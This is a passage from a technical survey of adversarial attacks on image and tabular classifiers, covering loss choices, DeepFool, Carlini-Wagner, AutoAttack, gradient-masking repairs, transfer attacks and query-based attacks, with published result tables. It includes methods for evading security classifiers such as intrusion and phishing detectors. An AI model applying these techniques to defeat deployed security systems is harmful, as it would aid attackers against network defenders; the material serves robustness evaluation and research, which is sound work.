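where z_y is the true class's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. The numerator measures the true class's lead over its strongest rival, and the loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label.

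The earlier cat picture has scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship, so its DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. Multiplying the scores by ten leaves the DLR loss at −0.4, but reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.13 to about two billionths, which 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. The altered picture, with scores of 3.9 for cat and 4.1 for dog, has a DLR loss of about +0.05.

To test both changes, Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. They ran each version of PGD for 100 iterations with 5 restarts.

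| Loss | Average robust accuracy, best fixed-step PGD | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Score margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The fixed-step version in the table uses momentum and a step size of ε/4, which most often gave the lowest accuracy. The score margin is the numerator of the DLR loss. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin lowered accuracy by more than four points, while the step-size rule lowered it by one or two, so the choice of loss mattered more in these tests than the choice of step size. Dividing the margin by the score range, as DLR does, helps mainly on networks where the plain margin does poorly. On individual networks, the plain margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

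### Finding the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues handled the search for the smallest perturbation as a trade-off between size and loss. For a chosen target label t, they minimised

c·‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, t)

while keeping every pixel value valid. If the constant c is large, size dominates and the perturbation may be too small to reach the target. If c is small, the perturbation reaches the target but is longer than necessary. The attacker repeats the minimisation with different values of c to find the shortest perturbation that works. For each value they used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The attack is slow because every value of c requires its own optimisation.

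DeepFool avoids the trade-off by estimating where the boundary is and moving there. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier with two labels, for which the shortest route to the boundary is a straight line at right angles to it. If s is the score and its sign decides the label, the step is

δ = −s·∇s / ‖∇s‖₂²,

and its length is |s|/‖∇s‖₂. A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool takes this step, computes the score and gradient again, and repeats until the label changes. Since the steps may converge to a point exactly on the boundary, it finally multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to get across.

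At x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), the three-input network has s = 0.8 and ∇s = (3, −2, −0.5), so ‖∇s‖₂² = 13.25. The step is

δ = −(0.8/13.25) × (3, −2, −0.5) ≈ (−0.181, 0.121, 0.030).

A single step reaches the boundary at (0.419, 0.521, 0.430), where h₁ and h₂ both equal about 0.532 and s = 0. One step is enough because the network is linear along this path, and the step's ℓ2 length is 0.8/√13.25 ≈ 0.22. The overshoot then lowers s to −0.016, which changes the label to B.

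With more than two classes, DeepFool applies the same formula to the score difference between the current class and each of the others, then steps towards the boundary it estimates is closest. This requires a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Papernot and colleagues' software library lets the user set how many classes to test.

DeepFool cannot guarantee the smallest perturbation, because it never revises a step it has taken. In the three-input network, for example, the unit h₂ is off at the starting point (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), so s = 1.25 and ∇s = (2, −1, 0.5). DeepFool's first step has length 1.25/√5.25 ≈ 0.55. h₂ switches on along the way, so the step lands well inside the region labelled B, where the search stops. The nearest boundary point, (0.394, 0.504, 0.351), is only about 0.37 from the start, so DeepFool overestimates the distance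 by almost half.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the L-BFGS search on several networks. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length, and the running time for one image.

| Network and images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 0.11 s | 100%, 0.02 s | 25%, over 4 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0%, 0.22 s | 13%, 0.05 s | 3.9%, over 7 s |
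| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 12%, 0.18 s | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 0.8 s | 4.7%, 0.08 s | not given |

DeepFool found somewhat smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and took about a thirtieth of the time or less. The comparison with FGSM is less informative because it exaggerates DeepFool's advantage. The researchers gave FGSM one ε for a whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, although most of the images would have needed a smaller one. They also measured FGSM's perturbations by their ℓ2 length, even though FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack.

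The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returns to the trade-off between size and loss but makes it easier to optimise. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ),

where zₜ is the target's score and κ is the lead that the attacker wants the target to have, often zero. This margin loss stops falling once the target leads by κ, and from then on the attack only shortens the perturbation. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the target, so an attack that minimises it can push further past the boundary than it needs to.

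A change of variables keeps the pixels valid without clipping, so the attacker can use standard optimisers. The attacker writes each value of the altered image as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w, which can be any real number, while the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. According to *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, the attack was perhaps the first to use Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. A drawback is that nearly black or white pixels change slowly as w changes, because the derivative of a pixel value v with respect to w is 2v(1 − v), which is close to zero when v is near 0 or 1.

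The attacker then searches for the smallest c that succeeds, usually by binary search. In the three-input example at (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), with κ = 0, the margin equals s while the label is A. Moving against the gradient by δ = −u∇s gives a squared length of 13.25u² and lowers s to 0.8 − 13.25u, so the whole expression is smallest at u = c/2. With c = 0.06, the attack stops halfway to the boundary, at s ≈ 0.4. With any c above 0.121, it reaches the boundary and gives the same perturbation as DeepFool, with length 0.22. In a real network, a very large c makes the size term negligible during the optimisation, and the resulting perturbation is often longer than necessary.

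Many papers use only the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's (CW) attack. When Mądry and colleagues list a "CW" attack, they mean PGD maximising this margin within a fixed perturbation budget. Such results test the choice of loss and should not be read as results for the full CW attack, which searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation.

A perturbation that stops just past the decision boundary is easy to undo. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack each adversarial example again, lowering the model's confidence in its current label until the label changes, and take the new label as the correct one. They expect the correct label to be harder to recover when an example lies far from the boundary or when a targeted attack has moved it to a class the model considered unlikely. An attacker can try to avoid this correction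 by setting κ above zero in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which moves the example farther past the boundary.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that evaluators would not have to tune anything for each new defence. It consists of

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 iterations;
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes;
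- FAB, a search for the smallest perturbation, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that reads only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

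*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, which builds on DeepFool's projection onto a linearised boundary. At each step, FAB also pulls the search towards the original image. When it crosses the boundary, it moves part of the way back and continues, so it can shorten a perturbation that DeepFool would have accepted. It can also restart from a random point whose distance from the original image is half the length of the best perturbation found so far.

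One of Croce and Hein's two reasons for combining attacks is that certain attacks failed badly on some networks, but at least one of the four always worked well. The table shows robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
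| Trained on PGD examples by Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Trained with a substitute for cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Trained with a penalty on its input derivatives | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| With discontinuous units in place of ReLUs | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have measured 89% robust accuracy for the second network, when the true figure was zero. The gradient-free attack did best on the fourth network, whose gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. Across 49 networks, the targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, never trailing the best of the four attacks by more than 12 percentage points. The largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.

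The other reason is that attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the targeted DLR attack left 33.61% of the images correctly classified and FAB left 31.19%, but only 29.35% were correctly classified under every one of the four attacks.

Targeting specific wrong classes can also make an attack stronger. With the DLR loss, nine targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case by more than 12 points. Each targeted run aims for a different wrong class, while an untargeted search tends to move toward whichever wrong class scores highest at the time.

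AutoAttack remains in wide use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 validation images for each model and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and variety of attacks.

### The attacks compared on one network

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is the most useful for comparing attacks directly because so many have targeted it. The figures below come from Croce and Hein and use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network labels 87.14% of unaltered images correctly. The number of passes through the network listed for each attack is the maximum per image, calculated from the attack's settings.

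| Attack | Gradient steps | Forward passes | Backward passes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 2ε, 5 restarts | 500 | 500 | 500 | 46.46% |
| PGD on the score margin, step ε/4, 5 restarts | 500 | 500 | 500 | 45.82% |
| PGD, step ε/4, 5 restarts | 500 | 500 | 500 | 44.83% |
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4, 5 restarts | 500 | 500 | 500 | 44.81% |
| Auto-PGD, one run | 100 | 100 | 100 | 44.75% |
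| Auto-PGD, 5 restarts | 500 | 500 | 500 | 44.56% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 900 | 900 | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 900 | about 1,800 | 900 | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 | about 7,800 | 1,900 | 44.04% |

Where the table names no loss, PGD and Auto-PGD use cross-entropy. On this network, a single run of Auto-PGD does slightly better than PGD with five times as many steps, and the attacks after it add little. The difference between well-tuned PGD and the full AutoAttack is 0.79 points, or 79 of the 10,000 test images. The conjecture that other gradient attacks would not do much better than PGD has therefore held up well for the network it was based on. Cross-entropy also does better than the score margin here, although the score margin does better on average over 43 networks, so the best loss depends on the model.

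Attacks with fewer steps reduce accuracy less. Mądry and colleagues reported 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, slightly more than the one in the table, so the two may not have identical weights. Even so, most of the gain over FGSM evidently comes within the first 20 steps.

### SDM and the high-loss failures of PGD

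An attack can raise the cross-entropy loss without changing the predicted label. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. The first has a loss of 1.196. The true class has only 30% of the probability, but the other 70% is spread over nine classes, none with more than 20%, so the label is still correct. The second has a lower loss, 1.057, because the true class has 35%. But a single wrong class has 57%, so the label is wrong. An attack that only maximises the loss would select the first version.

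The Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) attack works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the true class. Each later stage widens the gap between the strongest wrong class and the true class while lowering the probability of one other leading class, so that the freed probability goes to the strongest wrong class. A 100-step run goes through five 10-step stages twice. On one ResNet-18, an attack on the score margin succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed. SDM failed on only 20 of those images.

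The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images on which each attack succeeded against two ResNet-34 networks, with a budget of 8/255. One network was trained on PGD examples in the ordinary way, and the other with MART, a later variant that treats misclassified images differently. PGD, the margin attack and SDM each took 500 steps, and Auto-PGD took 50 steps from each of 10 starts.

| Attack | Ordinary training on PGD examples | MART |
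|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% |
| Score margin | 56.28% | 53.70% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of Auto-PGD | 59.02% | 55.35% |

SDM beats Auto-PGD by 1.5 points on the first network and 5 on the second. Much of the larger lead probably comes from the loss function. The simple margin attack also beats Auto-PGD by more than 4 points on the MART network, which suggests that Auto-PGD was maximising cross-entropy. AutoAttack already corrects for this with its DLR runs, and it beats SDM by an average of 0.25 points across eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks.

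SDM's main advantage over AutoAttack is speed. Liu and colleagues report that it needs 15% to 20% as much computation as AutoAttack on the CIFAR networks. On a large ImageNet model, SDM reached a 70.31% success rate in 3.12 GPU hours, while AutoAttack reached 70.52% in 111.92 GPU hours. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM in AutoAttack raised the success rate by an average of 0.41 percentage points on the CIFAR networks.

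The team that designed SDM made all these measurements. They also chose its numbers of cycles, stages and steps by testing on some of the same networks, including the two in the table, whereas Auto-PGD's settings had been fixed since 2020. In the paper's own results, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead of SDM at large budgets, despite the text's claim that SDM is the strongest individual attack at every budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%.

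### Attacks can only lower the estimate

An attack can miss an error that exists, so the robust accuracy it measures is only an upper bound. The length of a perturbation that changes the label is likewise only an upper bound on r, the distance to the boundary, because the nearest error may be closer. DeepFool, for example, estimated a distance of 0.55 when the true distance was 0.37.

These bounds have often been far too high. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and larger than 30 for 8 of them. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every error.

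A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. For one MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, such a proof covers 93.32% of the test images, and AutoAttack leaves 93.96% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, with 64 of the 10,000 images undecided. Most networks have no such proof, so their robust accuracy could be anywhere below their accuracy under the best attack so far.

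## When the gradient is misleading or unavailable

Apart from Square Attack, every attack described so far relies on the gradient. But a model can have adversarial examples close to most images even when its gradients do not lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks on such a model fail, so its measured robust accuracy is far too high.

The three-input network behaves this way if it rounds each input to the nearest tenth before computing the score. At (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) the score is still 0.8, but a tiny change to any input has no effect because the rounding removes it. The gradient is zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the input where it is. There is still an error nearby. Lowering x₁ by 0.16 and raising x₂ and x₃ by 0.16 gives (0.44, 0.56, 0.56), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6, 0.6). The score there is −0.3, so the label is B.

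### Three causes and their repairs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trace gradient masking to non-differentiable steps, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients. They call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design rather than being learned in training.

Rounding is an example of a non-differentiable step, and so is JPEG compression. The attacker can get around such a step with a differentiable stand-in. The forward pass runs the real step, so the scores are correct, and the backward pass uses the derivative of a similar smooth function. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the step g returns something close to its input, as rounding does, the stand-in can simply be the identity function:

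∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

In the rounded three-input network, this recovers the gradient (3, −2, −0.5), and one signed step of 0.16 finds the error. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps than usual. The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

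Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers had attacked the encoded network with a method made for discrete inputs, which left 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each threshold's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that budget.

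Random defences cause a different problem. If the model resizes each image at random, or switches off random units, a gradient describes only one version of the model, and the next prediction comes from another. The repair is to attack the average over the random choices t. Since

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

the attacker can draw several random versions, compute a gradient for each and average them. This is known as Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops units inside the network. Its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step.

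Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence processes the image through a long loop before classifying it, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive iterations. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000. An attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then optimising z. The attacker can also use BPDA and treat the whole loop as the identity.

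Gradient masking can occur without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that two ordinary networks trained on voting data gave zero gradients because their confidence had reached the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The same fault stopped FGSM on distilled networks. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem in the voting networks.

### Nine published defences

Athalye and colleagues tried these repairs on the nine defences with claimed white-box robustness but no formal proof at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. The last column shows the remaining accuracy under their attacks.

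| Defence | Images | Cause of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | non-differentiable step | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | non-differentiable step | 5% |
| Compression, cropping and other input transformations | ImageNet | non-differentiable steps, some random | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | randomness | 0% |
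| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards likelier ones | CIFAR-10 | vanishing gradients | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces images with generated ones | MNIST | vanishing gradients | 55% |
| Training on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |

Cascade adversarial training's 15% is a weaker result than it looks because its ℓ∞ budget was only 0.015, while most of the others were 0.031. It counts among the defences that held up, since its designers had run a strong attack and claimed only what that attack supported.

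The paper that introduced random resizing and padding reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested, which used a small fixed set of resizing patterns. It dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT needs to sample only a few of them at each step, and it reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

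The table gives results for each defence alone, so it understates the accuracy of defences that their designers had combined with training on adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding with such training kept 30% accuracy, down from a claimed 80%. Training on PGD examples without the encoding kept about 50%.

The detector is the weakest evidence for the count of seven. Its designers had not meant it as a defence, and Athalye and colleagues did not attack its gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for the undefended classifier, and the detector failed to flag them. They only partially defeated Defense-GAN, the one exception among the seven, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. Its generator can produce adversarial examples, so a version that always found the nearest generated image would have had no robustness. The real version searches imperfectly, which disrupted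 the attack.

### Warning signs

An attacker with more knowledge, more steps or a larger budget should do at least as well as one with less. Athalye and colleagues list five results that break this rule or otherwise suggest that a gradient attack has failed:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the weights beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
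- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

The third result is suspicious because an attacker with no limit could replace the image entirely. The second result had already appeared in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, where accuracy was 67% on examples made on a different network and 80% under the white-box attack.

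These signs show that an attack is missing errors, but the fault may lie in its settings. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a study of cybersecurity classifiers, found that PGD did less damage than FGSM to a small neural network. On one intrusion-detection dataset, accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 was 0.761 under PGD and 0.713 under FGSM. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM always used the whole budget. With steps of 0.05, PGD lowered the average to 0.679. (Their own explanation blames the small budgets, but ten steps of 0.01 fall short only at the large ones.)

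Checks based on this list are now common in papers on defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports that attacks on its defence grew stronger with more iterations and larger budgets, and that Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks. Some evaluations are less thorough. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) calls shallow intrusion-detection networks inherently robust after testing only FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, three attacks that cannot rule out masking.

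The checks can distinguish between two defences of the same type. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested models that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One model, Hyperprior, withstood attacks that took gradients through it but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used differentiable stand-ins. Attacks using the true gradient were the strongest or a close second against another model, CRDR. At a budget of 16/255, a stand-in sometimes did better, so CRDR may partly mask its gradients when the inputs are far from ordinary images.

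A more direct check compares the gradient with measured changes in the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) picked random directions v of length 1 and compared the slope from backpropagation with

(J(x + ηv) − J(x − ηv)) / 2η.

The two differed by 0.001 to 0.01, which the paper takes as evidence against masking. But a random direction in 150,528 dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, so with the median gradient length of 1.67, the typical slope would be only about 1.67/√150,528 ≈ 0.004. If the reported differences are absolute, they are about as large as the slopes. Even perfect agreement would only show that the gradient is correct at that point, and following it could still lead to a poor local maximum.

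### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, report a large gain in robustness that these checks can test. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and the other by reinforcement learning. The second network picks a label, half the time uniformly at random and otherwise by drawing from its own class probabilities. It earns a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded choices more likely.

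Their main CIFAR-10 result uses a six-layer convolutional network and 250 steps of ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 7.0. That budget is 14 times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget and allows a typical change of 32 brightness levels per pixel value.

| Attack | Accuracy, usual training | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
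| Examples made on the usual network, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack, last in AutoAttack | 11.60% | 11.96% |

The network trained by reinforcement learning shows two of the warning signs. Adversarial examples made on the other network left it with 8.29% accuracy, while examples made with its own gradients left it with 55.77% at the same budget. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 2.0 to 7.0 also lowered its accuracy by only 13 points.

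The ℓ∞ result is even clearer. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so it also fits within the ℓ2 budget of 2.0. True robust accuracy at that ℓ2 budget therefore can't be above 15.76%, but ℓ2 PGD only reduced accuracy to 69.05%. It failed to find adversarial examples that exist for at least 53% of the test images.

The AutoAttack rows also show almost no advantage, but they need careful reading. Zou and colleagues give the budget as 7.0 without clearly stating the norm. The usual network's accuracy is so close to its ℓ∞ PGD result that the budget may have been 7/255. In their full results, the second and third attacks have identical figures for every network, which suggests each column is a running total. The last row would then show accuracy after all four attacks, not under Square Attack alone.

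Zou and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning makes the errors harder to find without removing them. The cosine similarity between successive PGD gradients was about 0.8 for the usual network and −0.2 for the one trained with reinforcement learning, so the attack on the second network kept partly reversing direction. They also blame smaller gradients, but ℓ2 PGD scales every gradient to the same length, so a small gradient does not shorten its steps.

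The attack's settings are probably partly responsible. An ordinary pretrained ResNet-18, with no reinforcement learning, kept 67.61% accuracy under the same ℓ2 PGD. Examples made on an adversarially trained version reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 58.02%, so PGD was missing errors on this model too.

The team also combined reinforcement learning with training on adversarial examples, and some of that gain remained under the stronger attacks. In the last column of the AutoAttack results, the combination had 32.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 19.55% for adversarial training alone. The lead was only about one point on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the combination was also 12 points less accurate on unaltered images. Reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 epochs and ordinary training for 100, so the longer training may account for part of the CIFAR-10 gain. The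 evidence suggests gradient masking when reinforcement learning is used without adversarial training.

### Gradients from a surrogate model

An attacker without the weights cannot backpropagate through the target model but can use a surrogate, another model trained for the same task. The attacker crafts a perturbation on the surrogate and submits the altered image to the target. Models trained on similar data share many errors, so the perturbation often works on both. Crafting it requires no queries to the target and avoids any masking in the target's gradients.

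*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works for more than a hundred attacks. Most of them used a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way as the surrogate. The attacks altered 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. The table gives the share of altered images that each model misclassified. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters across it.

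| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Iterated FGSM fooled the surrogate almost every time but transferred worse than single-step FGSM because its perturbations overfit the surrogate. Adding momentum raised the transfer rate to every target in the table. MEF looks for regions where the loss stays high around the altered image, so that a slightly different model is likely to err there too. OPS computes gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image.

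Attacking several surrogates at once also helps. When Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

Targeted perturbations transfer much less well. OPS fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images when any wrong label would do, but produced the attacker's chosen label on only 19.7%, even with 300 steps instead of 10. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, had the best targeted results, with success rates of 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT.

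The success rates count every misclassified image, including any that the target would have misclassified without an attack. On the benchmark's adversarially trained target, iterated FGSM scored 39.7%, even though it transferred poorly to the ordinary models, and the momentum attack scored 40.6%. Most of the misclassifications counted in these scores were probably mistakes that the model already made on the original images.

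### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the target returns its scores or probabilities, an attacker can instead estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. The forward finite-difference estimate for value j is

ĝⱼ = (J(x + h·eⱼ) − J(x)) / h,

where h is a small number and eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. For the three-input network (without rounding) at (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), with the score s in place of the loss and h = 0.01, the attacker makes four queries. The first returns 0.8 for the original input, and the others return 0.83, 0.78 and 0.795 as each value goes up in turn. Dividing the changes by 0.01 gives 3, −2 and −0.5, the exact gradient.

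A finite-difference estimate of the gradient takes d + 1 queries, one for the original input and one for each of its d values. The centred version, which queries both x + h·eⱼ and x − h·eⱼ for each value, is more accurate on a curved loss but takes 2d queries.

| Image | Forward estimate | Centred estimate | 100 PGD steps, forward estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | 3,073 queries | 6,144 queries | 307,300 queries |
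| ImageNet, d = 150,528 | 150,529 queries | 301,056 queries | about 15 million queries |

Attackers can save queries by estimating only some of the derivatives at each step, though the resulting direction is less complete. Square Attack estimates no derivatives. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that raises the loss. AutoAttack runs it with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. HopSkipJump needs only the predicted label. It uses binary search to find a point on the decision boundary, then samples around that point to estimate which way to move.

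### When the score is piecewise constant

Finite differences also need the score to respond to small changes. With rounding in the three-input network, h = 0.01 returns three zeros. Increasing h to 0.1 gets past the rounding and recovers (3, −2, −0.5), but only because the jumps are evenly spaced and the attacker can guess how far apart they are.

Tree-based classifiers have no such regular spacing. A decision tree compares features with thresholds and returns a constant for each combination of outcomes. XGBoost, a widely used method, adds up many small trees, so its score is flat except where a feature crosses a threshold. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost classifiers on four cybersecurity datasets with Square Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, which uses forward finite differences. The table gives accuracy averaged over ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

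| Dataset | Unaltered accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses, 48 features | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15, network intrusions | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, network traffic, 10 features | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021, encrypted traffic, 83 features | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely lowered accuracy even though it used 980 queries for each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. More queries did not help. Average accuracy stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO estimated 12% or all of the derivatives at each step, and in a separate test it stayed at 0.920 from 20 steps to 200. On UNSW-NB15, estimating more derivatives lowered average accuracy from 0.964 to 0.852, presumably because some of the small changes crossed thresholds.

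Each result comes from a single run on 300 test examples, or 120 for HopSkipJump, and some of the altered network records might be impossible in real traffic. The gaps between ZOO and Square Attack are still too large to attribute to sampling error.

ZOO did better against random forests, which average many trees. It lowered the average on the phishing data from 0.977 to 0.915. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to smoother boundaries. A random forest is also piecewise constant, but theirs had deeper trees on this dataset, which probably gave a small change more thresholds to cross.

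On XGBoost, ZOO's estimated derivatives are zero or close to it. ZOO moves each feature according to the sign of its estimate and ignores the size, so a tiny, meaningless difference can move a feature as far as a real derivative would. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the resulting perturbation as effectively random noise. On the phishing data, it lowered the classifier's average accuracy by only 0.001.

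## Why random noise rarely changes the label

Random changes to an image usually have as little effect as ZOO's had on the phishing data. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that crafted perturbations affected neural networks much more than random noise did. A flat decision boundary and many input values are enough to produce this difference.

### Noise near a flat boundary

The half-space model assumes that all the errors near an image x lie beyond one flat boundary at distance r from x. It is exact for a two-class linear classifier, and it approximates a network wherever the gradient hardly changes. Let n be the unit vector pointing from x straight to the boundary. In this model, the loss gradient points in the same direction as n.

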